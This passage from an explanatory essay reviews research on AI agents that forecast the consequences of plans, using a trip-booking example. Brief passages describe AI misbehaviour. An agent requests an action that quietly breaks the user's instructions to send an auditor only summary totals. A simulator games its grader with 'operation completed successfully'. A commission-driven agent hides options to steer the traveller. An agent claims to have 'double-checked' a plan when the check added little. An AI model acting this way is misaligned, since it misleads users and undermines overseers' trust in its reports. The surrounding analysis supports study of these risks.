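The study also does not show whether the extra confidence was justified. After the first session, one participant planned to spend less time checking replies one by one. Another had begun to skim because the system flagged problems. A third skimmed a reply and thought everything was resolved until a flag showed otherwise. These flags are useful, but the method behind them was right in 93 of 100 test scenarios, so a user who relies on them will probably miss something eventually.

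Two organisers later used DoubleAgents for three real events, after rehearsing with simulated versions of the people they planned to invite. They still approved every action. One said the simulation could not be skipped, but had to return to it during the event because "real life is super complex". In the laboratory study, the researchers wrote the speakers' descriptions themselves, so participants may mostly have prepared for problems the researchers could imagine.

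### Do previews lead to better decisions?

In *DoubleAgents*, people reported how they felt about the agent. Two other studies from 2026 measured what people did when they saw consequences in advance.

In *Foresee*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people instructions through a headset while they painted on a tablet, played a survival game and mixed a cocktail. In one of the three tasks, each person also saw generated previews of what could go wrong later. For example, a sun painted on the same layer as the landscape looks fine at first, but moving it later means repainting part of the background. The previews also compared different ways to do a step.

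Across the three tasks combined, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between previews and ordinary guidance in how well people did the tasks or understood them afterwards. In the painting task alone, people with previews completed 83% of the steps correctly without a recorded error, compared with 47% for those with ordinary guidance, but each group had only eight people and the analysis was exploratory. Previews may have helped with painting because mistakes in a layered image can stay invisible until later, whereas some participants could work out the cocktail steps from common sense. Participants also did the tasks themselves rather than judging an agent's plan.

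Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied approvals in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report it built from the raw invoice data. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Different groups saw different amounts of information:

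| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

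Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The facts are the same in the last two rows, so comparing them shows the effect of stating the consequence. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so stating the consequence may help a good deal or not at all.

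The consequence in this study was also easier to establish than a simulated one. The system worked it out from a record of the agent's past actions and the action it was about to take, so people did not have to judge a forecast. Even so, when a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence. A trip preview would often have to explain chains like these, such as how a late first flight leads to a missed wedding.

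Previews may be more useful for working out what to plan for. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) let five emergency planners experiment with a simulated evacuation of a graduation ceremony attended by more than 12,000 language-model agents. The planners could change an announcement, add an exit or ask a simulated person why they had run in a particular direction. They compared different branches of the simulation and found weaknesses in their planning that they had not recognised before. When the simulated crowd behaved unexpectedly, the planners questioned their assumptions.

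That fits He and Lim's claim that exploring futures reveals hidden constraints, although the evidence comes from five people in one setting. It also matters whether the weaknesses are real. One user of *SenseWalk*, a tool that simulates how visitors move around a venue, said the paths looked reasonable but still wanted to know "how close they are to what people would do in reality" (*SenseWalk* (2026)).

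### Imagining that the plan has failed

People can look for weaknesses in a plan without a simulator. In a premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down why. The idea is that people find it easier to explain a failure than to predict one, and that they may feel freer to voice doubts when everyone is asked to.

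Klein drew on *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They found that people explained an event more fully when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Certainty seemed to matter more than whether people imagined the event in the past or the future. But a longer list of reasons is not necessarily more accurate, and the experiments did not test whether people could foresee real failures.

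For the trip, an agent could ask the traveller to imagine getting home and wishing she had booked differently, and to say what went wrong. She might answer that she missed a wedding the agent didn't know about. The agent could then simulate each flight to estimate how likely it is to get her to the wedding on time.

It probably makes sense to ask the decision-maker what could go wrong before showing her any simulated futures, because seeing a list of risks could make her stop looking for others. Cognitive forcing designs that make people answer before they see advice follow similar reasoning. An experiment could test asking first and then showing simulations, using plans with planted errors like those Ghosh and colleagues used.

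### Too much to read

Several futures take more effort to judge than one proposal. He and Lim acknowledge this and warn that futures people cannot use in their decisions only add noise. In Hossain's study, people who saw the combined consequence took twice as long over each decision as those who saw a short description, and reported a much higher workload.

Making the previews optional does not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues tested early versions of their system with six people, participants valued the extra previews but rarely opened them. One said, "I do not want to think about these things while carrying out the task." The last two participants saw possible mistakes next to the instructions, and they did consult them.

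The best compromise is probably to show simulated consequences automatically only for decisions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that nearly all of them were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first, but they did not want to be interrupted while it searched their files. The paper adds that previewing every step may be infeasible when later actions depend on earlier results.

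### What the agent leaves out

Another objection is that whoever selects the futures can steer the choice without saying anything false. Suppose an agent shows the cheap flight, the later flight for $50 more and a third for $300 more, but leaves out one that costs only $20 more and has a two-hour connection. The cheap flight then looks better than it should, even if every forecast shown is correct. An agent whose maker earns a commission on the cheap flight would have a reason to do this.

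The traveller may not notice the gap. In the trial with data analysts, people often did not ask their agent about alternatives. A screen with three options could also make the traveller feel that she has already compared enough.

An honest agent can also leave out something important by accident. If it shows three randomly chosen rollouts of the cheap flight, there is an 86% chance (0.95³) that none of them includes the overnight stay. If it shows only the most likely future, she will see only a future in which she makes the connection. The agent should therefore accompany a few detailed rollouts with a display of all the outcomes, such as the 20 dots, in which one dot represents the overnight stay.

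A fixed rule for which flights to show would give the agent less influence over the traveller's choice. The agent could always show the cheapest flight, the one that arrives earliest and the one least likely to cause a missed connection, say how many others it left out, and let the traveller ask for more. Someone still has to choose the rule, and it might leave out a flight to a different airport.

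The risk of steering is a reason to let her change what the agent compares, but not a good reason to go back to asking her to approve a single flight, which leaves out even more. If she can add "arrive before the wedding" as a condition, the agent has to search again for flights that meet it, including ones it had left out.

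## How a simulation can mislead

An agent could show the traveller every flight worth considering and still mislead her, because its simulator may be wrong about what would happen if she took each one. Small errors can build up over a long plan, and an agent that searches for the best plan may pick the one its simulator overrates most. A model that simulates its own plan may repeat the mistake it made when writing the plan. A detailed forecast may also persuade people more than it should.

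### Errors that build up

A step-by-step simulator bases each prediction on the previous one. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the simulator gets all ten steps of a ten-step plan right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), limits how far such errors can distort a plan's estimated value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual version and prove a tighter one. Suppose a plan has *H* steps and earns between 0 and 1 point at each, so it is worth at most *H* points. Let *d* be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong outcomes at any step. For example, if a train has a 70% chance of being on time and the simulator puts it at 80%, *d* is 0.1. If the simulator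 knows how many points each situation earns, the usual lemma is

error in the plan's value ≤ *d* × *H*(*H* − 1) / 2.

Halving the one-step error halves this bound, but doubling the length of the plan roughly quadruples it.

The usual lemma lets the simulator misplace another *d* of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated probabilities still overlap. After *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − *d*)ᵗ, and only the remainder can distort the value. Adding up the remainders gives

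error in the plan's value ≤ *H* − (1 − (1 − *d*)ᴴ) / *d*.

With *d* at 0.1, the two bounds are as follows, as shares of the most the plan could be worth:

| Steps | Minimum overlap after the last step | Usual bound | Tighter bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| 20 | 12% | 95% | 56% |
| 30 | 4% | 145% | 68% |

These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr construct one in which a plan actually earns a point at every step, but the simulator gives it a 10% chance per step of falling into a dead end. Every error then lowers the estimate, and no later step corrects it.

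Real plans often have some slack, so a small prediction error may not matter. If a train arrives ten minutes later than predicted, a traveler with an hour to change trains will still make the connection, but one with five minutes will miss it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bound on accumulated error that depends on the factor by which each step multiplies an existing error. If that factor is 1.2, the total after ten steps can reach 26 times the one-step error. If it is 0.8, the total stays below five times the one-step error.

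### How accurate language models are

In 2024, language models could not reliably predict even one step ahead. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about science and everyday life. When a step changed the game's state, GPT-4 predicted the whole new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on (up to 77.1%), than changes that then happened on their own, such as a cup filling with water (up to 49.7%). They calculated that at 59.9% per step, accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps.

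That calculation is probably too pessimistic for judging a plan, because it leaves out the steps that change nothing, which are easier to predict, and counts any wrong detail as a failure, even one that doesn't affect the plan. But overall accuracy can overstate how useful a simulator is for testing a plan, because a simulator can score well by predicting that nothing will happen. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a much smaller model trained on the same games rivalled GPT-4 overall but still trailed it on steps where something changed.

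Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how often models predicted the next state exactly:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples | Small model trained on records of the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventure | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shop | 56.7% | 79.1% |

They then let seven agents work inside the small model's simulations and replayed the agents' actions in the real environments. On the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 62% when the agents worked in the real environment from the start. In the online shop, the rates were 20% and 30%. The simulator could also overstate success by a wide margin. GPT-4o-mini won every simulated text adventure, but its actions won only 69% of the real games.

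The shop was hard to simulate because the model had to invent search results. The actions of another agent, GPT-4o, at first succeeded 56% as often as in the real shop, but this rose to nearly 100% when Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results. An agent planning a trip could similarly look up real timetables and prices and simulate only what it cannot look up.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows the same difficulty. On the Qwen Team's benchmark, the best score for simulating software development was 68.5 out of 100, but the best for web search was 37.8. Language models seem to simulate systems with fixed rules fairly well, but do much worse with systems that depend on changing facts, as travel mostly does.

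### Predicting the whole plan at once

Good one-step scores can hide poor long-range forecasts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, had models predict a simulated company's cash, customers and unresolved problems. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Method | One step ahead | Ten steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume nothing changes | 90.1 | 59.2 |
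| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, one step at a time | 92.2 | 72.2 |
| Trained model, all steps in one pass | 93.8 | 81.7 |

GPT-5.2's predictions of the next step were hardly better than assuming that nothing would change. The one-pass model lists only the changes that each action causes, and ordinary code applies them, so the model never has to build on its own description of an earlier state. Part of its lead came from extra training. When the researchers trained both versions the same way, the one-pass version led by an average of 3.1 points.

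They also planted a false fact, that the company would lose an extra $5,000 a week. This lowered the step-by-step model's score by 11.1 points on average, but the one-pass model's by only 1.7. They have not tested whether these better forecasts lead to better plans.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no existing remedy completely stops errors from building up. One remedy it recommends is returning regularly to observed evidence instead of trusting one long simulation. For an agent, this means simulating again once it knows the result of a real step.

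### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An agent that simulates several plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value the simulator overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs even if the simulator's estimates for each plan are right on average, because picking the highest estimate favours plans whose estimates happen to be too high.

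Suppose ten plans are each truly worth 100, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten errors will average about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 115 on average. With three plans, that figure would be about 108, and with 1,000 it would be about 132. Comparing more plans therefore increases the overestimate.

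If all the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. But the agent can mislead the traveller when it compares the plan with the highest estimate to an option whose value it knows. Suppose her usual route is worth 110. The plan with the highest estimate among the ten new ones will appear to beat it 82% of the time, and each time she switches she will lose 10.

The effect is smaller when the plans differ in actual quality, because the plan that scores highest is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper changed some of its figures but kept this conclusion.

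The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for such plans. If the true values of similar plans average *m* with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the adjusted value is

*m* + *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) × (simulated value − *m*).

In the example with ten equal plans, *τ* is 0, so every estimate shrinks to 100. If *τ* and *σ* were both 10, an estimate of 120 would shrink to 110.

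When the simulator is equally unreliable about every plan, shrinking lowers the agent's expectations but doesn't change which plan ranks first. It can change the choice when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose *m* is 100 and *τ* is 10. If an unusual route has a simulated value of 120 and a *σ* of 20, its value shrinks to 104. If a familiar route has a simulated value of 112 and a *σ* of 5, its value shrinks only to about 110, so the agent should choose the familiar route.

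The agent needs values for *m* and *τ*, which it can estimate from earlier plans whose results it knows or from the current plans. If the simulated values vary no more than the simulator's errors alone would make them, the plans probably differ very little. Smith and Winkler use this approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the blogger's own paper proposed much the same remedy a year after theirs.

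The agent can also test the winner on a second simulator. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the winner's score on the second will average 100, its true value, so the agent should use that score as its forecast. If the agent instead tested several finalists on the second simulator and again picked the highest score, part of the bias would return.

Fresh rollouts on the same simulator are enough if the first estimate was off because there were too few of them, but if the simulator itself is wrong, the agent needs a different one. A travel simulator that leaves out queues will always favour packed itineraries, and an agent that searches hard enough will find the most packed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation, and suggests training several models and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

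A model can learn to exploit errors in the same way during training. The Qwen Team found that the simulator it was training had begun to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which earned them higher scores from the language model grading them. The team responded partly by using ordinary code to grade some of the predictions.

### When the planner and the simulator make the same mistake

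Suppose a language model wrongly believes that a museum opens on Mondays. It plans a Monday visit and simulates the trip, and the simulated traveller gets in. She gets in in all 300 rollouts, because each one starts from the same false belief.

A simulator can catch a planner's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one, so it helps if their errors are independent. Suppose 10 plans in 100 contain a serious mistake and the simulator normally misses 20% of serious mistakes. If its errors are independent of the planner's, two bad plans go undetected on average, but if it uses the same false assumptions that caused eight of the ten mistakes, at least eight do.

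Using several similar simulators helps less than it might seem. If *k* simulators each have errors of standard deviation *σ*, and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *k*).

With a *σ* of 10, averaging five independent simulators reduces the error to 4.5. If the simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 9.2. Language models from different companies probably fall between these two cases, since they are trained on much of the same text.

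He and Lim support their warning about over-optimistic simulations only with argument, so it would be worth measuring how often current models repeat a planning mistake when they simulate the plan. An experimenter could plant false beliefs in the planner, the simulator or both, and count how many bad plans pass the simulation.

A simulator trained mostly on good plans may be worst at predicting what happens in bad ones, although those are the plans it needs to catch. Li and colleagues found that a simulator trained on one capable agent's records was less reliable for weaker agents, which took actions that the records did not cover. In the science environment, the actions GPT-4o-mini chose in such a simulator succeeded in the real environment only 49% as often as those it chose while working there directly. Training the simulator on records from four different agents raised this to 81%.

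The best check uses a source independent of the agent's beliefs, such as the museum's website or a test copy of the booking system. A separately trained model may also help. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) considers both a small model that learns from recorded outcomes and the states that a language agent imagines for itself. The records can also be wrong or out of date, but there is less reason to expect them to be wrong in the same places as the agent.

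### How realistic simulated people are

Simulated people raise the same problem. In DoubleAgents, the system for organising seminars, Long and colleagues used one OpenAI model, o3, both to plan the organiser's work and to simulate the speakers' replies. If o3 treats an invitation as clear when planning, it will probably also simulate a professor who finds it clear, but a real professor may not.

In more encouraging findings from the cited research, language models behave much like people in economic games, and their simulated answers agree with the results of more than 80% of a collection of psychology experiments. But an experiment's result is usually an average over many people, so a model could correctly predict that reminders increase replies and still be wrong about whether a particular professor will find a second reminder rude.

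All ten people in the laboratory study said the simulated cases helped them trust the system, and one found the speakers realistic and true to their personalities. But participants could judge only whether a speaker matched the written description, not whether a real professor would behave that way.

The simulations missed some complications that arose in real use. One organiser wrote to nine speakers, and the first three to reply were available on the same dates, which created a harder scheduling conflict than any she had rehearsed. She had also discussed the seminar with one speaker on Discord but left this out of the early simulations, so the simulated speaker could not bring it up.

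Simulated people are therefore better for finding possible objections than for estimating how common those objections are. If a simulated tenant misreads a sentence in a letter about rent, the landlord can check whether it is ambiguous. But if 12 of 20 simulated tenants misread it, that does not mean 60% of real tenants would. To estimate the real share, the landlord would have to show the letter to some real tenants or compare earlier simulations with real tenants' replies.

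### When a forecast looks better than it is

Language models are better at making a forecast well formatted and consistent than at making it accurate. When three models graded the predictions in the Qwen Team's benchmark, all three gave the highest marks for format and consistency and the lowest for factual accuracy. A reader who judges a forecast by its format and consistency will therefore tend to overrate it.

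Detail can make a simulation more misleading. A forecast with five independent details, each 80% likely to be right, has only a 33% chance of being entirely right. Yet a story about a particular train, queue and hotel clerk may seem more believable than a vague one because it is easier to picture.

Some evidence suggests that rehearsing with a simulator raises people's trust. In the study of DoubleAgents, participants' trust in AI systems to act on their behalf rose from 3.2 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale over two sessions. One participant said they could trust the system with certain problems "since it already happens in the simulation". Two organisers later used DoubleAgents for a real event, and one of them sent some longer emails without reading them to the end.

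However, the study had no comparison group and did not compare vivid forecasts with plain ones, so the claim that vividness itself causes over-reliance is an inference. It is reasonable because explanations can make people accept an AI's advice whether or not it is right, but a forecast of consequences might also make people more careful. An experiment could show people the same forecast as a story or as a set of dots, make some of the forecasts wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong ones.

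An agent can present a forecast without overstating its certainty. It could mark which statements come from a timetable or database and which were generated by a language model. It could also show the simulator's record, such as how many trips went wrong out of the last 100 that it predicted would go well.

### When a flawed simulator still helps

To choose between plans, an agent only needs to know which is better. A simulator that overrates every plan by the same amount, such as 20 points, still ranks them correctly. But errors that the simulator shares with the planner can make the ranking wrong.

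Suppose one plan is truly 10 points better than another, and the simulator's error for each has a standard deviation of 10. If the two errors are independent, the simulator ranks the plans correctly 76% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, it ranks them correctly almost 99% of the time, although each estimate is as inaccurate as before. An agent can make the errors more alike by simulating both plans under the same conditions, such as the same weather and delays.

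Simulating plans before acting only works if the simulator responds to the differences between them. Wang, Gao and colleagues continued one company's history in three ways, including aggressive growth and cost-cutting. Of the four models they tested on these versions, only the one-pass model made predictions that reliably followed the actions in each.

A simulator can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide for choosing between plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. When the goal was further away, planning with the two versions that predicted single steps most accurately worked less well than acting at random. This evidence is limited because it comes from three versions and one task, and the versions also differed in how much history they used. But it suggests testing a simulator on the decisions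 it will be used for.

A simulator can also help by exposing one serious failure before an agent takes an irreversible action. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout in an online shop and buy only if the simulation predicted success. With up to two of these checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, and GPT-5's rose from 51% to 53%. All seven agents improved at least slightly, even though the simulator predicted only 79% of the shop's responses exactly.

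More checking was not always better. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo succeeded only 26% of the time. Li and colleagues think repeated checks changed the agent's later behaviour. Another possible reason is that a bad purchase is more likely to pass when there are more attempts. If a bad purchase passes 20% of the time and the results are independent, the chance of it passing at least once in ten attempts is 89%.

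A warning can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as someone can check it cheaply. Suppose 5% of plans have a flaw that would cost $1,000, and the simulator flags 60% of those plans but also 20% of the sound ones. Only about 14% of its warnings are right. If checking a warning costs $5 and always shows whether the plan is flawed, the checks cost an average of $1.10 per plan and prevent an average loss of $30 per plan.

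The same simulator is harmful if it replaces a better check. If the traveller would have found 80% of the flaws herself, but stops looking whenever a simulation goes well, one more plan in every 100 will fail, which costs her an average of $10 per plan.

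## Revising the plan and repeating the cycle

When a simulation exposes a flaw, the agent, the person or both must change the plan. How quickly they find a better one depends largely on what they learn about the flaw.

### What goes back to the planner

Suppose the traveller's plan consists of six bookings, and the simulator predicts that she could miss the wedding. The planner could receive several kinds of feedback:

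| Feedback | Example | What the planner can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | The plan fails | Change something and try again |
| A score | 62 out of 100 | Keep the changes that raise the score |
| The step that failed | The connection | Leave the other five bookings alone |
| A counterexample (one rollout in which the plan fails) | The first flight lands 50 minutes late, after the last onward flight has left | Rule out every alternative that would fail in the same way |
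| A new preference | She would give up the dinner to be sure of the ceremony | Judge all the plans by a different standard |

Suppose each booking has five alternatives, and only one of these 30 changes would fix the plan. A planner that knows only that the plan failed, and tries the changes in random order, will need 15.5 attempts on average. If it knows that the connection is the problem, the average falls to three. With the counterexample it may need only one attempt, because it can look up which flights would still get her there after a 50-minute delay.

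A plan's score can show whether a change helped, but it doesn't identify what to change. A plan could score 62 because a short delay is likely or because there is a small chance of missing a wedding, and these problems call for different remedies.

A counterexample is only one rollout, so a plan revised to handle it may still fail in other ways. The new plan needs fresh rollouts, which also remove some of the bias that comes from picking the plan that looked best (the optimizer's curse). A new preference changes the goal, so the agent also has to reconsider plans it rejected earlier, such as those that missed the dinner.

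In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) measured how much specific feedback helps. They gave two small language models four attempts at each of 50 text adventure games. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The basic error message stated only that the command was not allowed. The fullest feedback also named the command and listed 12 others that would work at that point. The model's next plan won the game.

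| Feedback after a failed attempt | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic error message | 14 | 8 |
| Which command failed | 18 | 9 |
| Which command failed, and what would work instead | 36 | 29 |

Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives. The models seem to have needed information about the game more than an explanation of their mistake. Extra attempts did not make up for the missing information, since on a subset of 15 games, models given only the basic error message won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

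In earlier experiments with GPT-4, the amount of feedback often made little difference. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, kept most of the benefit of detailed feedback by asking the same question again until a reliable outside checker accepted the answer. This can work when each attempt takes little effort and has a reasonable chance of success. If attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59% with four attempts and 96% with 15. But a traveller is unlikely to review 15 itineraries, so specific feedback matters more when a person takes part in every round.

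### Outside checkers and self-criticism

In 2024, many researchers doubted that language models could plan at all. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that a model should only propose plans and leave the checking to other programs. In the LLM-Modulo framework, each outside checker examines one aspect of the plan, such as its budget or timing. A controller collects the errors and sends them back to the model, which proposes another plan. The cycle ends when a plan passes all the checks for correctness.

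GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. With an outside checker, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. On a travel-planning benchmark, the framework did about six times as well as earlier methods. However, the best of those methods had solved only 0.7% of the tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the framework must still have failed at most of them.

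A plan that passes is correct only by the checkers' own rules, which may not mention the wedding.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated rounds. People help to write the checkers' rules and clarify the goal, but they do not prompt the model repeatedly, because that would take too much of their time and could hide who was doing the planning. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this second risk to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. Similarly, someone who keeps objecting until the plan is right may have found all the mistakes themselves. The drawback of keeping people out is that they must say what they want near the start, whereas He and Lim expect people to discover some preferences only when they compare simulated futures.

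One reason for using outside checkers was that models were bad at checking their own work. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning tasks, its results mostly got worse. It often rejected a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one.

Self-criticism proved useful in later work. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, to go through its plan one action at a time, check whether each action was possible, and write down the resulting state. This raised its success rate on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it would have reached with a perfect checker. On a harder set of puzzles, the same instructions raised success from 56% to about 80%, while a general request to evaluate the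 plan raised it only to 57.5%.

The self-criticism worked when the model simulated the plan. The model could simulate it accurately because the prompt contained all the rules of the puzzle, but nobody could supply all the rules for a trip. Most of the remaining errors were bad plans that the model had accepted, and these errors matter most before an irreversible step.

### How reasoning models changed the picture

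Results from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have overturned the claim that language models cannot plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new tasks, some requiring plans of hundreds of steps. In a second version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the meaningful names so that the models could not rely on familiar words.

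| Planner | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Any valid plan solves these tasks, even if it isn't the best one, and the task descriptions include all the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used far more computing power than the conventional program and still failed almost a third of the tasks. A checker is therefore still useful, though there are now fewer bad plans for it to catch.

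The evidence on self-correction is less encouraging. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that when reasoning models reflect on an answer, they mostly confirm it. They often write more solutions after the first, and *FoE* (2026) found that 67% of correction attempts in the first solution fixed the error, compared with only about 5% in later ones. The other attempts in later solutions were false corrections or refusals to change anything. When an agent tells its user it has "double-checked" a plan, the check may therefore have added very little.

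How someone asks a model to check its answer can still affect the result. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes an experiment on 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. Prompting the model to consider why it had failed, and what would happen if it acted differently, could improve the result.

Outside feedback has a better record than a model's own feedback. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on several kinds of task, and external or stronger feedback improved the results in every comparison it lists. In one, GPT-4 repaired 33% of faulty programs with its own feedback and 53% with feedback from people. GPT-4 is an old model, but this is one of the few direct signs that a person can improve the revision step.

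A model may also be good at checking steps but poor at recognising that a goal is out of reach. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning made the models better at telling whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly better at working out which situations some sequence of actions could reach. An agent with this weakness could keep revising an itinerary when no flight arrives before the ceremony. The strongest current models may do better, but an exhaustive search of the timetable would show whether any flight arrives in time.

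### Plan ahead, act once, look again

Even a carefully revised plan depends on forecasts, and some of them will be wrong. Engineers deal with this through receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Use the simulator to plan several steps ahead.
3. Carry out only the first step.
4. Go back to step 1.

The horizon is how far ahead the plan extends, and it moves forward with every step. WebDreamer, the web agent that predicts the result of each click, planned this way with a horizon of one step.

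Revising the plan helps mainly because each observation replaces a forecast, so errors have less chance to build up. Suppose a trip has five steps, each with a 10% chance of a surprise that would ruin a fixed plan. The fixed plan works 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the agent can plan around three-quarters of the surprises, each step has only a 2.5% chance of ruining the trip, and the trip works 88% of the time (0.975⁵).

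Revising the plan works only if the agent can still change course. If the first step is to buy a non-refundable ticket with a one-hour connection, the agent may later learn of a delay but cannot undo the purchase. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead is more likely to make such mistakes, because it may not foresee the consequences. It therefore needs to look further ahead before taking irreversible steps, and it helps to take steps that provide information first.

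Paying to keep a step reversible can also be worthwhile. Suppose a non-refundable ticket costs $400 and a refundable one costs $30 more. If there is a 10% chance that the wedding will be rescheduled, the option of a refund is worth $40 on average. A simulator that follows a fixed plan will miss this benefit because the simulated traveller never cancels her ticket. To include it, the simulator has to let her replan within each rollout.

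Replanning also makes it unclear what the traveller has agreed to. If she approves a plan on Monday and the agent has changed three steps by Wednesday, she has not approved the current plan. But asking her about every change would bring back approval fatigue. A sensible compromise is to let the agent make reversible changes within limits she has set, such as a price and an arrival time, and ask her about the rest.

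### When to stop simulating

Another simulation is worth its cost only if the result might change the decision. Its value is

(expected value of the best choice after seeing the result) − (expected value of the best choice now).

The agent should simulate again only if the benefit outweighs the money and time required, including any time the traveller spends reading the results.

Suppose missing the connection would cost her $300, and the later flight, which avoids the risk, costs $50 more. The agent assigns equal probability to a 10% risk and a 30% risk. The average is 20%, so the cheaper flight has an expected loss of $60, and she should take the later flight.

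A perfect simulation would reveal the true risk. If it is 30%, she still takes the later flight and gains nothing. If it is 10%, the cheap flight's expected loss is only $30, so she switches and saves $20. Each result is equally likely, so the simulation is worth $10. A less reliable simulation is worth less:

| How often the simulation picks the right risk | Expected loss on the cheap flight if it picks 10% | Her choice in that case | Value of the simulation |
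| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $30 | Cheap flight | $10 |
| 80% | $42 | Cheap flight | $4 |
| 60% | $54 | Later flight | $0 |

The simulation in the last row is worthless even if it costs nothing, because she takes the later flight whatever it predicts.

Whether to run a second simulation depends on the first result. Suppose a simulation that is right 80% of the time gives 10%, so she now prefers the cheap flight. A second, independent simulation has a 32% chance of giving 30% instead. That would return her to even odds, and she would save $10 by going back to the later flight, so the second simulation is worth $3.20. If the first simulation had given 30%, a second would be worth nothing, because the later flight is still the better choice at even odds. Two further simulations that both gave 10% would change her mind, though, so an agent that considers only one more simulation at a time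 can stop slightly too early. Simulations that share the same errors are worth less than these figures.

Time pressure adds to the cost of simulating. If there is a 2% chance that fares will rise by $100 while the simulation runs, waiting costs $2 on average. A simulation worth $4 is then worth running only if its other costs are below $2. If the chance is 5%, waiting costs $5 on average, which is more than the simulation is worth, so she should book the later flight now.

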